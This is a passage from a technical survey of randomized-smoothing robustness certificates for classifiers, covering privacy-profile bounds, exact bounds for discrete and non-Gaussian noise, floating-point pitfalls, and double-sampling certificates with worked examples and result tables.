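We have to estimate the expectation in the bound from finitely many noisy copies. The bound holds for every λ and κ, so we can choose them using one batch of copies and compute a confidence bound from a fresh batch. Rare low scores make the estimation difficult, because a moderate sample may contain none and a perturbation can make them much more common.

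### Privacy profiles and trade-off functions

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) returns to differential privacy. It attributes the weaker bounds in earlier privacy-based certificates to their coarse descriptions of the noise, either a single pair (β, γ) or a Rényi divergence, and replaces them with one of two complete descriptions.

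The first is f-differential privacy, where f is again not the classifier. It describes a pair of noise distributions by their trade-off function. For each false-alarm rate a, this function T(a) gives the smallest rate of missed detections that any test can achieve when it tries to tell the two distributions apart. For Gaussian noise,

T(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The worst classifier in the Neyman-Pearson lemma is the best such test with false-alarm rate 1 − p_A. Its missed detections are the votes that A keeps at x + δ, so A's worst-case share is T(1 − p_A). The paper notes that this mainly restates the original problem, since one still has to find T.

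The other description is the privacy profile, which lists the smallest γ for every β. These are the hockey-stick divergences for all thresholds. The paper proves that the profile and the trade-off function determine each other, including when the allowed changes aren't symmetric. In terms of the profile γ(β), A's share at x + δ is at least the maximum over β of

e^(−β)(p_A − γ(β)).

The maximum has to include negative values of β, which the usual definition of privacy excludes. For p_A = 0.9 and a perturbation of 1.28σ, the best β is −0.82, which gives γ = 0.68 and a bound of 2.27 × (0.9 − 0.68) = 0.5, the exact worst-case share. If β could not be negative, this bound would certify a radius of only 1.05σ, the total variation radius.

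For noise on a single input, the privacy profile gives the same radius as the standard formula but takes more work to compute. It is more useful when there are several random steps in sequence. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker changes both the training data and the test input, so a certificate has to cover randomness in training as well as noise at test time. Trade-off functions describe such combinations exactly, but there is no practical way to calculate the result for steps of different kinds. Rényi divergences are easy to add but give weaker guarantees. Privacy profiles can be combined numerically, using existing software and analyses from privacy research.

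The paper tests this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. It combines Gaussian noise on the test input with one of two randomised training methods: DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients during training, or Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains separate models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. For DP-SGD, the paper proves tight guarantees against adding and removing training examples and reports larger certificates than an earlier method. Part of the gain comes from treating each combination of additions and removals separately instead of using one worst-case profile for all.

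## Computing the exact bound when the noise is not Gaussian

Divergence bounds don't require the whole distribution of the likelihood ratio. Since 2019, researchers have also found ways to compute the exact bound, or get close to it, for several kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

### What makes the Gaussian case easy

The Gaussian calculation is easy because the likelihood ratio depends on a single Gaussian variable and all perturbations of the same length have the same worst-case share. With other noise, the ratio's distribution may have no formula, and the most damaging direction may be unknown. Listing every noisy input is possible in principle when the data are discrete, but an image of 784 black-and-white pixels has about 10²³⁶ of them.

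Missing the worst attack direction makes a certificate false, which is more dangerous than the unnecessarily small certificate that a loose divergence bound gives. Lee and colleagues work out the exact radii for uniform noise, which shifts each coordinate by an amount between −γ and γ. If p_A = 0.9 and the attacker changes a single coordinate, class A keeps its majority for changes up to 0.8γ. If the attacker changes all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, A can lose its majority when each changes by only 0.00033γ. Anyone who checked only the single-coordinate attack would therefore certify an ℓ∞ radius 2,400 times too large.

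### Grouping discrete outcomes by likelihood ratio

For discrete data, Lee and colleagues use noise that keeps each coordinate's value with probability α and changes it to each of the K other values with probability β = (1 − α)/K. They measure perturbations by the ℓ0 distance, the number of coordinates changed. Because α and β are the same for every coordinate and value, every perturbation of r coordinates has the same worst-case share.

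Suppose a noisy input differs from x in u coordinates and from the perturbed input in v coordinates. Its probability is α^(d−u)β^u under the noise at x and α^(d−v)β^v under the noise at the perturbed input, so the likelihood ratio is (α/β)^(u−v). The algorithm then runs as follows for each r:

1. Put all noisy inputs with the same u and v into one group, and count them with a combinatorial formula.
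2. Sort the groups by likelihood ratio, lowest first.
3. Assign groups to class A in that order until A's share at the perturbed input reaches one half, splitting the last group if necessary.
4. Record A's share at x. Any input with a larger p_A is certified against r changes.

The answer is exact. There are at most (d + 1)² groups, and counting their members takes a number of steps proportional to d³. For each α and r, the calculation took less than a second on MNIST and about four days on ImageNet. But the recorded threshold doesn't depend on f, so it can be reused for every model with inputs of that size.

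*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) computes the same bound from far fewer groups. Lee and colleagues kept both probabilities constant within a group, which makes the counting simple, but the worst-case calculation only needs their ratio to be constant. Coordinates where the original and perturbed inputs agree contribute the same factor to both probabilities, so they cancel out of the ratio. For binary data this leaves r + 1 groups, one for each possible number of flips among the r changed bits. For data with more than two categories there are 2r + 1 groups, and neither count depends on d.

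Suppose the noise flips each bit with probability 0.3 and the attacker changes three bits.

| Changed bits that the noise flips | Probability at x | Probability at the perturbed input | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.343 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.189 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.441 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.343 | 12.7 |

The top two rows give A a probability of 0.216 at the perturbed input. The remaining 0.284 needed to reach 0.5 comes from the third row and corresponds to a probability of 0.284/2.33 = 0.122 at x. The threshold is therefore 0.343 + 0.441 + 0.122 = 0.906, and it does not depend on the number of bits in the input.

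Grouping matters most for graphs, where each possible link between two nodes is a bit and a graph with n nodes has about n² of them. Most of these bits are 0, so Bojchevski and colleagues use a small probability for adding links and a larger one for deleting them. The number of groups is still only one more than the number of changed bits. If the links and the nodes' attributes have separate noise settings, the total number of groups is the product of the numbers for each. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of distinct flip probabilities. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) needs many of these probabilities, so it uses a variance-constrained certificate with a closed form instead.

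Rounding can cause errors in these calculations. With α = 0.8, noise leaves an ImageNet image unchanged with probability about 10^(−14,588), which is far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. Lee and colleagues warn that working with logarithms leads to uncontrollable errors, so they use exact large integers and round the threshold up, which can only make the certificate more conservative.

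### The level-set method

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* handles continuous noise whose density has a simple shape, such as one that is the same in every direction and falls with distance from the centre. With this noise centred at x, all points on a sphere around x have the same density. With the noise centred at x + δ, the points on that sphere nearest x + δ have the highest density. The part of the sphere where the likelihood ratio exceeds a given threshold is therefore a cap facing x + δ, and the area of a cap has a known formula. Adding up the caps over all spheres reduces an integral over thousands of dimensions to a one-dimensional integral over the sphere's radius.

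For a general density q, the method uses level sets, the surfaces on which q is constant. Let N be the set of noise vectors with the highest likelihood ratios, where the worst classifier returns the wrong class. Its probability at x is

P(N) = ∫₀^∞ ∫ t / ‖∇q(z)‖ dz dt,

where the inner integral runs over the part of the level set q(z) = t that lies in N. The layer between densities t and t + dt has thickness dt/‖∇q(z)‖, which explains the denominator. A similar integral gives the probability of N at x + δ.

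For each radius on a grid, a binary search finds the N that has probability one half at x + δ, and a table stores the probability of N at x. For Gaussian noise, the entry at radius 1.28σ would be 0.1. The certified radius for an input is the largest radius whose entry is at least 1 − p_A.

The method is exact for a given noise distribution and perturbation, but it is exact for a radius only if no other perturbation of the same length is worse. Symmetry guarantees this for spherically symmetric noise and ℓ2 attacks. Otherwise the table gives only an upper limit on the safe radius, not a certificate. Numerical integration error could also make an entry too large, so a strict guarantee needs a bound on that error.

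### The differential method

The same paper's differential method asks how fast the wrong classes' share can grow. For each share p, let m(p) be the largest possible increase per unit of distance, over all classifiers with that share and all directions. The share has to rise from 1 − p_A to one half before the prediction can change, so the certified radius is at least

R = ∫ dp / m(p), taken from p = 1 − p_A to p = 1/2.

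For Gaussian noise, this is the slope argument described earlier, and the integral gives the standard radius. That radius is exact because the same half-space is the worst classifier at every step. With other noise, different classifiers may be the worst at different steps. The integral then allows a faster rise than any single classifier can produce, so the radius is still valid but smaller than it could be.

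The method often produces a formula. Take noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), and let the attacker be limited in ℓ1. Moving x along one coordinate changes the density only where that coordinate has the largest noise. There are 2d such regions, counting both signs, and each has probability 1/(2d). A worst-case classifier can put the wrong class in all of the region where the density rises, so m(p) = 1/(2dλ) as long as p is at least 1/(2d) and at most 1 − 1/(2d). The radius is

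R = 2dλ(p_A − 1/2).

With p_A = 0.9, this is 0.8dλ. The largest coordinate of this noise averages dλ, and uniform noise with γ = dλ has the same ℓ1 radius.

If each coordinate's noise is drawn independently from the same symmetric, log-concave density, the exact ℓ1 radius is the inverse cumulative distribution function of one coordinate's noise, evaluated at p_A. Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise all meet this condition. Where both methods apply, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* found almost identical radii at the dimensions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

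In ImageNet experiments from 2020, uniform noise gave 42% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 2, compared with 26% for Laplace noise. Both radius formulas are exact, so a tighter bound can't explain the difference. The uniform noise produced a different smoothed classifier with a better balance of accuracy and robustness.

### A dual bound with one free number

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, reach the exact bound through a Lagrangian dual. The result is the hockey-stick bound in another form. For any number t ≥ 0,

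A's share at x + δ ≥ t p_A − E[max(t − r(X), 0)],

where r(X) is the likelihood ratio at a noisy copy X of the input. The best t gives the exact worst-case share. For Gaussian noise with p_A = 0.9 and a perturbation of length σ, the exact worst-case share is 0.611. Setting t to 1, 2 and 4 gives 0.517, 0.609 and 0.531, so even a poor choice certifies the prediction here.

Certifying a whole radius requires maximizing the expectation on the right over all allowed δ. This is intractable in general, as a reviewer noted in the NeurIPS reviews published with *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Zhang and colleagues prove where the maximum lies for the noise they use. With densities proportional to ‖z‖₂^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)), the worst ℓ2 perturbation can put its whole length into one coordinate. For ℓ∞ attacks, they replace ‖z‖₂^(−k) with ‖z‖∞^(−k), and the worst perturbation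 changes every coordinate by the full amount. In both cases the same δ is worst for every t, so the best t gives the exact bound.

The expectation has no formula for this noise, so they estimate it from random samples and allow for the error with a confidence interval. With 100,000 samples, t = 2 and a failure probability of 0.001, the interval extends 0.012 either way. This part of the calculation doesn't run f, so it is practical to use ten million samples, which narrows the margin to 0.0012.

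The new noise raised certified accuracy in ℓ2 by only one to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that gains of about one point were statistically significant. For ℓ∞ changes of 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. On ImageNet, neither the new noise nor Gaussian noise gave useful ℓ∞ certificates.

### Searching for the bound numerically

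*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) removes the need for a new proof for each kind of noise. It accepts any continuous noise density and any ℓp distance. For a trial perturbation, it samples the noise to estimate the distribution of the likelihood ratio, then uses binary search to scale the perturbation until the worst-case shares of the top two classes are equal. It searches for the direction in which the scaled perturbation is shortest using a particle swarm, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. The whole process takes less than 10 seconds per image.

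Hong and colleagues call the result "approximately tight", and their curves lie close to the exact ones for Gaussian and Laplace noise. But if the swarm misses the worst direction, the program reports a radius larger than the exact one, which isn't safe. They also conclude that one earlier radius for Pareto noise is loose because it falls below theirs, but that conclusion depends on the search having found the minimum. Their smoothed classifiers withstood every attack they tried, though this doesn't prove the radius correct.

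### Inputs that are partly discrete

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* considers an attacker who may change both an image and the text that comes with it. It treats finding the worst case as a fractional knapsack problem, which means filling a limited space with items that can be divided. The items are the noisy inputs. Each takes up space equal to its probability at x, and the total space is p_A. The goal is to fill that space with the least total probability at the perturbed input, which is done by taking the items in order of likelihood ratio, as in the grouping algorithm.

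With Gaussian noise on the image and independent noise on the text, the joint likelihood ratio is the product of the two separate ratios. Let P(w) and P′(w) be the probabilities of the noisy text w before and after the attack, let ρ(w) = P′(w)/P(w), and let s be the length of the image perturbation divided by σ. The threshold t solves

p_A = Σ P(w) Φ(s/2 + (log t − log ρ(w))/s),

and A's worst-case share is

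Σ P′(w) Φ(−s/2 + (log t − log ρ(w))/s),

where both sums run over all noisy texts. The Gaussian part makes the first sum rise continuously with t, so there is exactly one solution and no item has to be cut.

Separate certificates for the text and the image don't combine into a joint one. Suppose the text is a single yes-or-no entry that the noise flips with probability 0.3, and p_A = 0.9. A's worst-case share is 0.77 if the attacker changes only this entry, and 0.61 if the attacker only moves the image by σ. If the attacker does both, the share falls to 0.49, and A may lose its majority.

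The formula is exact for a single altered text. To cover all texts within the attacker's budget, the method either lists them or uses noise that makes every text with the same number of changes equivalent. The only other approximations are the estimate of p_A and two binary searches, all of which the method rounds conservatively.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* tests this on a safety filter that reads text and images together. Computing the bound takes less than a second per example, while running the filter on 10,000 noisy copies for each of several text budgets takes about 500 seconds. On 100 selected examples, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token of text, and 3.99 when the attacker could change only the image. Both radii are large partly because the threshold for flagging an input is only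 0.0046% of the votes.

### Rounding in the noise itself

Even the standard Gaussian formula can fail on a computer, as Voráček and Hein (2022) show in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. They built a base classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always does. In floating-point arithmetic, the check succeeds almost every time if the input is 210/255 plus noise, but only 46% of the time if it is 0 plus noise. With σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

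When a computer adds noise to a number, rounding leaves traces of the original number in the result, so the noisy copies of two nearby images can overlap much less than the proof assumes. Voráček and Hein give a sampling procedure that avoids this problem and takes almost no extra time for images whose brightness levels are stored as whole numbers. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, the corrected certificates were very similar to the usual ones.

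### Computability against tightness

The last column leaves out rounding in the noise itself.

| Method | Exact for a known p_A? | Cost of the bound | Can numerical error make it unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian formula | yes, for ℓ2 | negligible | no |
| Grouping by both probabilities | yes | up to four days per noise setting and r on ImageNet, once | no, with large integers |
| Grouping by ratio only | yes | r + 1 groups for binary data | yes, without enough precision |
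| Level sets | yes, if the worst direction is known | one table per noise distribution and dimension | yes, unless one bounds the integration error |
| Differential method | for some noise; otherwise too small | often a formula | no, where there is a formula |
| Lagrangian dual | yes, at the best t, if the worst direction is known | random samples, without running f | only with the small probability that the confidence interval fails |
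| Numerical search | approximately | under 10 seconds per image | yes, if it misses the worst direction |
| Mixed discrete and Gaussian noise | yes, if it covers every allowed text | under a second per example | no, with cautious rounding |

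## Measuring the classifier under a second noise distribution

All the bounds so far use votes under a single noise distribution, the one that defines the smoothed classifier g. We can also run the base classifier f on copies of the input with noise from a different distribution, which we call the probe noise. These extra runs don't change g, but they rule out every classifier that would have voted differently on them. Let q_A be the probability that f returns the winning class A under the probe noise.

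### How a second probability narrows the consistent set

In the earlier example with four possible noisy inputs, a fragile classifier and a robust one both had p_A = 0.7, so that number could not distinguish them. The fragile classifier returns A on outcomes 1 and 2, which gives A a share of 0.3 at the perturbed input. The robust one returns A on outcomes 1, 3 and 4, for a share of 0.8. The table adds two probe noises that we might use.

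| Outcome | Probability at x | Probability at x + δ | Uniform probe | Central probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Under the uniform probe, q_A is 0.5 for the fragile classifier and 0.75 for the robust one. Each outcome's probability at x + δ happens to be twice its probability under the uniform probe minus its probability at x. Any classifier's probability of class A at x + δ is therefore 2q_A − p_A, which is 0.3 for the fragile classifier and 0.8 for the robust one. Here, p_A and q_A together determine this probability exactly.

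The central probe is much less useful. The robust classifier has q_A = 0.6 under it, but a random classifier with p_A = 0.7 can have the same q_A. This random classifier returns A 86% of the time on outcome 1, always on outcome 2, and 29% of the time on outcome 3. Its share at x + δ is 0.37, so the bound rises only from 0.30 to 0.37, and we still can't certify the prediction.

Suppose inputs have one coordinate, the slab classifier f returns A between −1.645σ and 1.645σ, and the probe is Gaussian noise with half the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. Then f returns A with probability p_A = 0.9 under the smoothing noise and q_A = 0.999 under the probe noise. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other classifier with p_A = 0.9 has such a high q_A, because f's errors lie where the probe noise is least likely relative to the smoothing noise. Together, p_A and q_A therefore determine f, and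 using both raises the certified radius from 1.28σ to the true radius of 1.64σ.

If the inputs have 3,072 coordinates and the slab still depends on only one of them, both measurements stay the same, but the certified radius drops back to about 1.28σ. The smoothing noise now nearly always has a length close to 55σ and the probe noise a length close to 28σ, so the two almost never reach the same points. A perturbation of one or two σ hardly changes these lengths, so the perturbed input's noisy copies also lie about 55σ from the original input. The measurement at 28σ therefore doesn't rule out that f behaves like a half-space at 55σ. A useful probe has to sample the points where the perturbed input's noisy copies fall.

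### The generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma

Herman Chernoff and Henry Scheffé extended the Neyman-Pearson lemma to several measurements in 1952, and Ettedgui and colleagues apply their version to smoothing. Let μ_Y be the density of the smoothing noise around x + δ, and let q₁, …, q_n be the densities of the noises under which we measure f at x. One of these is normally the smoothing noise itself. Choose positive thresholds k₁, …, k_n, and let S be the set of points z where

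μ_Y(z) ≤ k₁q₁(z) + … + k_n q_n(z).

**Lemma.** Suppose h takes values in [0, 1], and its average under each q_i is at least the probability of S under q_i. Then E[h(Y)] ≥ P(Y ∈ S).

The proof is the one for a single measurement, with k₁q₁(z) + … + k_n q_n(z) in place of t μ_X(z).

To obtain a certificate, we choose thresholds so that the probability of S under each noise distribution is no larger than f's measured share for class A. P(Y ∈ S) is then a valid lower bound on A's share at the perturbed input. If all the probabilities match exactly, this bound is the exact worst case over the consistent set. Poorly chosen thresholds that meet the condition give a smaller but still valid bound. Adding another noise distribution cannot lower the exact worst case.

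### How many noises would be enough

The perfect certificate is A's lowest actual share within the allowed distance. Theorem 2 of Ettedgui and colleagues applies when the smoothing noise is uniform on a cube and the decision boundary isn't pathological. Under these conditions, for any attack size and any error ξ > 0, some finite set of probe noises gives a bound within ξ of the perfect certificate.

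The proof divides the space around x into a grid of small cubes and measures f under uniform noise on each cube. If f returns A throughout a cube, the measured share of A there is 1, and the bound counts the cube as A. It counts every other cube as entirely wrong. The only loss comes from cubes that the decision boundary crosses, which fill less space as the grid becomes finer.

The theorem shows that noise measurements contain enough information in principle, but collecting it requires too many probes to be usable for images. Cutting each side of the region into just two pieces gives 2^3,072 cubes for a CIFAR-10 image, or about 10^925. Finite samples also can't establish that f returns A on all of a cube.

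Prior knowledge can replace most of the probes. If we know that the wrong class fills a cone with its tip at x, we only need the cone's angle, which Ettedgui and colleagues find using two uniform noises on concentric balls. For example, in three dimensions a cone that fills a quarter of the ball must have an angle of 60 degrees between its axis and its side. The angle then lets us compute the perfect certificate. If the tip is some distance from x, we can first enlarge the noise ball until errors appear and then measure the angle. But many other shapes also fill a quarter of the ball, so the certificate is valid only if the boundary really is a cone. Ettedgui and colleagues suggest that a few concentric noises might also suffice for networks with piecewise linear boundaries, but they don't prove it.

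Even with a moderate number of probes, finding the thresholds k_i requires the probability of S under every noise, and each probability is an integral over as many dimensions as the input has. Theorem 3 of Ettedgui and colleagues reduces the integral to two dimensions when the probes are Gaussian and the smoothing noise is the same in every direction. Whether a point belongs to S then depends only on its position along the line from x to x + δ and its distance from that line, so we can sample these two numbers instead of whole images. With n uniform noises, S can take at most 2ⁿ forms, and the search becomes combinatorial. For most other noises, changing one threshold changes all n probabilities, which must then be re-estimated from samples. Ettedgui and colleagues call this a hard stochastic optimisation problem and leave it open, so they computed no certificates of this kind for trained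 networks.

### Double sampling: the problem with two constraints

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* keeps the computation manageable by using one probe noise. Let X and Y be noisy copies of x and x + δ as before, and let Z be a copy of x with probe noise. The problem is to

minimise E[h(Y)] over functions h with values in [0, 1], with E[h(X)] = p_A and E[h(Z)] = q_A.

The Lagrangian dual has two variables, λ₁ and λ₂, which act as the thresholds in the generalised lemma. The worst classifier returns A at the points where

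μ_Y(z) < λ₁μ_X(z) + λ₂μ_Z(z),

with λ₁ and λ₂ chosen so that it has the measured p_A and q_A. The paper proves strong duality, meaning that the dual loses nothing. Unlike the thresholds in the lemma, λ₁ and λ₂ may be negative, because the constraints are equalities. In the example with the uniform probe, they are −1 and 2.

Searching over two variables at once would be slow, but a suitable probe separates them. Let the probe be the smoothing noise truncated at length T, which means that we discard every noise vector longer than T. If a fraction m of the smoothing noise is shorter than T, then A has probability m·q_A inside the ball of radius T and p_A − m·q_A outside it. The worst classifier fills each of these regions separately, in order of likelihood ratio. For smoothing noise that is the same in every direction, the algorithm runs as follows:

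1. Choose a trial radius. By symmetry, one perturbation of that length represents all of them.
2. Take the most pessimistic p_A and q_A that the samples allow.
3. Use binary search to find the likelihood-ratio threshold inside the ball, λ₁ + λ₂/m, that gives A the share q_A there.
4. Use another binary search to find the threshold outside the ball, λ₁, that gives A the remaining probability.
5. Compute A's share at the perturbed input with a one-dimensional integral over the length of the noise. Increase the radius if the share is above 1/2, and reduce it otherwise.

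The integration routine keeps its error below 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the algorithm rounds every step so that any error can only lower the final share. On ImageNet, these calculations take about 3 seconds per image, while running the network on the noisy copies takes about 200 seconds.

In step 2, the lower ends of both confidence intervals are not always the worst case. In the example with the uniform probe, suppose the intervals are 0.68 to 0.72 for p_A and 0.73 to 0.77 for q_A. The share at x + δ is 2q_A − p_A. The two lower ends give 0.78, but the lowest possible value is 0.74, from p_A = 0.72 and q_A = 0.73. With q_A fixed, a higher p_A means that A has more of its probability on outcomes that become rare after the attack.

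*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* proves that the minimum is a convex function of p_A and q_A, and that the worst pair lies on the edge of the rectangle formed by the two intervals. The algorithm finds this pair by solving at most two ordinary Neyman-Pearson problems, each with a single constraint. In the example, it would select 0.72 and 0.73.

### One ideal probe

Theorem 1 of *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* states that, for two classes and smoothing noise with positive density everywhere, one probe can recover the true radius. The probe must cover exactly the region where f returns A. Then q_A = 1, so f returns A throughout the probe's region. The smoothing noise falls in that region with probability p_A, so f can't return A anywhere else. Together, p_A and q_A determine f except on sets of probability zero.

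For example, for the earlier ball classifier with p_A = 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions, using the smoothing noise truncated to that ball as the probe raises the certified radius from 1.28σ to the true radius of 10.1σ.

The theorem requires only one probe, whereas the grid needed an astronomical number, but to construct that probe we would already have to know the decision region. In practice we have to guess the region's shape, and the paper guesses a ball for ImageNet. With more than two classes, the corresponding result needs one probe for every class but one, or 999 for ImageNet.

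### A radius that grows with dimension

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which this guess works. For a chosen fraction P_con, let T be the length below which that fraction of standard Gaussian noise falls. The concentration assumption is that f returns the correct class with probability 1 when the noise is no longer than T. It places no condition on f for longer noise.

The smoothing distribution must also be a generalised Gaussian, the family introduced earlier, whose density has an extra factor of ‖z‖^(−2k) and whose average squared length is still dσ². The parameter k must satisfy d/2 − 15 ≤ k < d/2, and the probe is the truncated version of this noise. Under these conditions, the double-sampling radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d.

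Four steps lead to this result:

1. By the concentration assumption, q_A = 1, so f returns A throughout the ball of radius T.
2. Assume the worst outside the ball, where f might never return A. A's share at x + δ is then at least the probability that a noisy copy of x + δ lands inside the ball.
3. The squared length of the generalised noise has a skewed distribution, with a median below its mean. For every allowed k, it is at most 98% of its mean with probability slightly above one half. T² is at least 99% of that mean for large d, so more than half of the noise vectors end inside the ball with room to spare.
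4. A perturbation of length 0.02σ√d is nearly at right angles to most noise vectors and adds only about 0.0004dσ² to their squared length. More than half of them therefore still end inside the ball, and A keeps its majority.

Ordinary Gaussian noise lacks the skew that step 3 relies on, which fits the earlier result that the ball classifier's true radius under that noise grows more slowly than √d.

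An ℓ2 radius of 0.02σ√d guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ in any dimension. With σ = 0.5, that is 2.6 brightness levels out of 255. The proof requires d to be at least 25,000 and at least 20,000/P_con, so it covers ImageNet but not MNIST or CIFAR-10. The constant 0.02 is also very conservative. With P_con = 0.5 and the value of k that the paper uses for ImageNet, the probability in step 2 stays above one half up to about 0.29σ√d, or 111σ, while the theorem guarantees only 7.8σ.

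### Is the concentration assumption plausible?

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* supports the assumption with measurements of one trained network on 100 ImageNet test images. On many of these images, the network's accuracy stays almost perfect until the noise reaches about the typical length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, and then falls. The paper concludes that a significant portion of inputs may satisfy the assumption.

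Taken literally, the assumption can't hold for a useful classifier at this noise level. With P_con = 0.5, T is about 194, so the ball around x contains every image whose root-mean-square difference from x is less than 0.5 per colour value, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. These images include many photographs of other things. If f correctly classifies one of these photographs and all images very close to it, then f returns a different class on a small region inside the ball. That region has positive probability under the noise, though possibly far too little to detect by sampling.

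The realistic assumption is therefore that errors under short noise are extremely rare, and the radius depends heavily on how rare they are. In the paper's simulations, where the error probability inside the ball was exp(−d^a), the radius grew roughly as d^(a/1.18). At ImageNet's dimension, a = 0.2 corresponds to about two errors in 100,000 noisy copies, which is measurable, and the radius grows as d^0.17. Growth close to √d requires a near 0.5, where the error probability at this dimension is about 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

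### Certification experiments

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) compared the two certificates on the same smoothed classifiers, using generalised Gaussian smoothing and 100,000 noisy copies per image for each. The Neyman-Pearson certificate used all 100,000 to estimate p_A. Double sampling used 50,000 to estimate p_A and 50,000 to estimate q_A. Each of these two estimates had 99.95% confidence, so the double-sampling certificate held with 99.9% confidence, the same as the Neyman-Pearson certificate.

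The truncated probe from the theorem worked best on ImageNet, where concentration was stronger. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the paper instead used a generalised Gaussian with a smaller standard deviation than the smoothing noise, such as 0.4 instead of 0.5. The table shows certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 on 1,000 test images per dataset, using the best of three noise levels in each case.

| Dataset | Training method | Neyman-Pearson | Double sampling |
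|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian augmentation | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| MNIST | Consistency | 35.6% | 41.9% |
| MNIST | SmoothMix | 40.2% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian augmentation | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothMix | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| ImageNet | Gaussian augmentation | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet | SmoothMix | 10.1% | 12.1% |

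Gaussian augmentation trains f on noisy images, here using the generalised noise. Consistency and SmoothMix are training methods meant to give larger certified radii. Because both certificates apply to the same g, the gains come from recovered information rather than a more robust classifier. The gains also show that these networks aren't half-spaces, since the second measurement would recover nothing for a half-space.

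Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, independently repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, running each three times. Most of their CIFAR-10 figures came within two percentage points of the originals. For Gaussian augmentation at radius 2.0, they found 32.7% on MNIST and 6.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Why the gains fall short of the theorem

On ImageNet, Theorem 2 guarantees a radius of at least 3.9 with σ = 0.5 and 7.8 with σ = 1 for every image that satisfies its assumption. In the experiments with Gaussian augmentation, double sampling certified only 5.7% of images at radius 3.0.

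Much of this shortfall is sampling loss. In the 3,072-dimensional ball example, the certified radius was 10.1σ when q_A was known to be exactly 1. If we instead know only that f returns A on all 50,000 probe copies, we can conclude with 99.95% confidence that q_A is at least 0.99985. The consistent set then includes classifiers that err on the remaining 0.015% of the ball, and the worst of them has these errors in a cap on the side facing δ, about 3.6σ from x. As the attack moves towards the cap, the cap's probability rises quickly. Even if we know p_A exactly, the certified radius falls to about 3.4σ. With ten million probe copies, it is still only about 4.6σ.

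*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* found the same effect in simulations with generalised Gaussian noise, where allowing for sampling error quickly suppressed the certified radius's growth with dimension. The radius remained larger than the Neyman-Pearson radius and increased with the number of samples.

The training method also affects the gain. In one test, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius of an ImageNet network trained with standard Gaussian noise and smoothed with generalised noise. Training with the generalised noise itself gave better certificates overall but favoured the Neyman-Pearson method, so double sampling improved on it less. The paper suggests developing training methods for double sampling, since existing ones were designed for the standard certificate.

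### The cost of changing the smoothing noise

A larger gain over the Neyman-Pearson certificate doesn't necessarily produce a larger certificate than ordinary Gaussian smoothing can. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* reports that standard Gaussian noise, combined with strong training and the Neyman-Pearson certificate, gave "similar or slightly higher" certified accuracy compared with its own method.

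The table compares average certified radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using Gupta and colleagues' results and counting the radius of misclassified images as zero.

| Training method | Generalised noise, Neyman-Pearson | Generalised noise, double sampling | Standard noise, Neyman-Pearson | Standard noise, double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
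| Consistency | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.681 | 0.658 |
| SmoothMix | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.691 |

Switching from standard to generalised noise lowers the Neyman-Pearson average by about 0.07 with each training method. The second measurement recovers at most 0.032 of that loss. With standard noise, it makes the certificate slightly smaller.

The small decrease comes from splitting the samples. If f returns A on every copy, p_A alone certifies a radius of 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, but only 3.6σ with 50,000 copies at the stricter confidence level. Double sampling gives no gain for the same reason as in the 3,072-dimensional slab example. On CIFAR-10, the smoothing noise, with standard deviation 0.5, has a length close to 27.7, and the probe noise, with standard deviation 0.4, has a length close to 22.2. Each length varies by much less than the difference between them. The generalised noises overlap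 far more, with the middle 90% of lengths running from about 18 to 37 for the smoothing noise and about 15 to 29 for the probe noise. Gupta and colleagues also varied k and found that double sampling outperformed the standard certificate only when k was within about 15 of d/2, where the lengths vary most.

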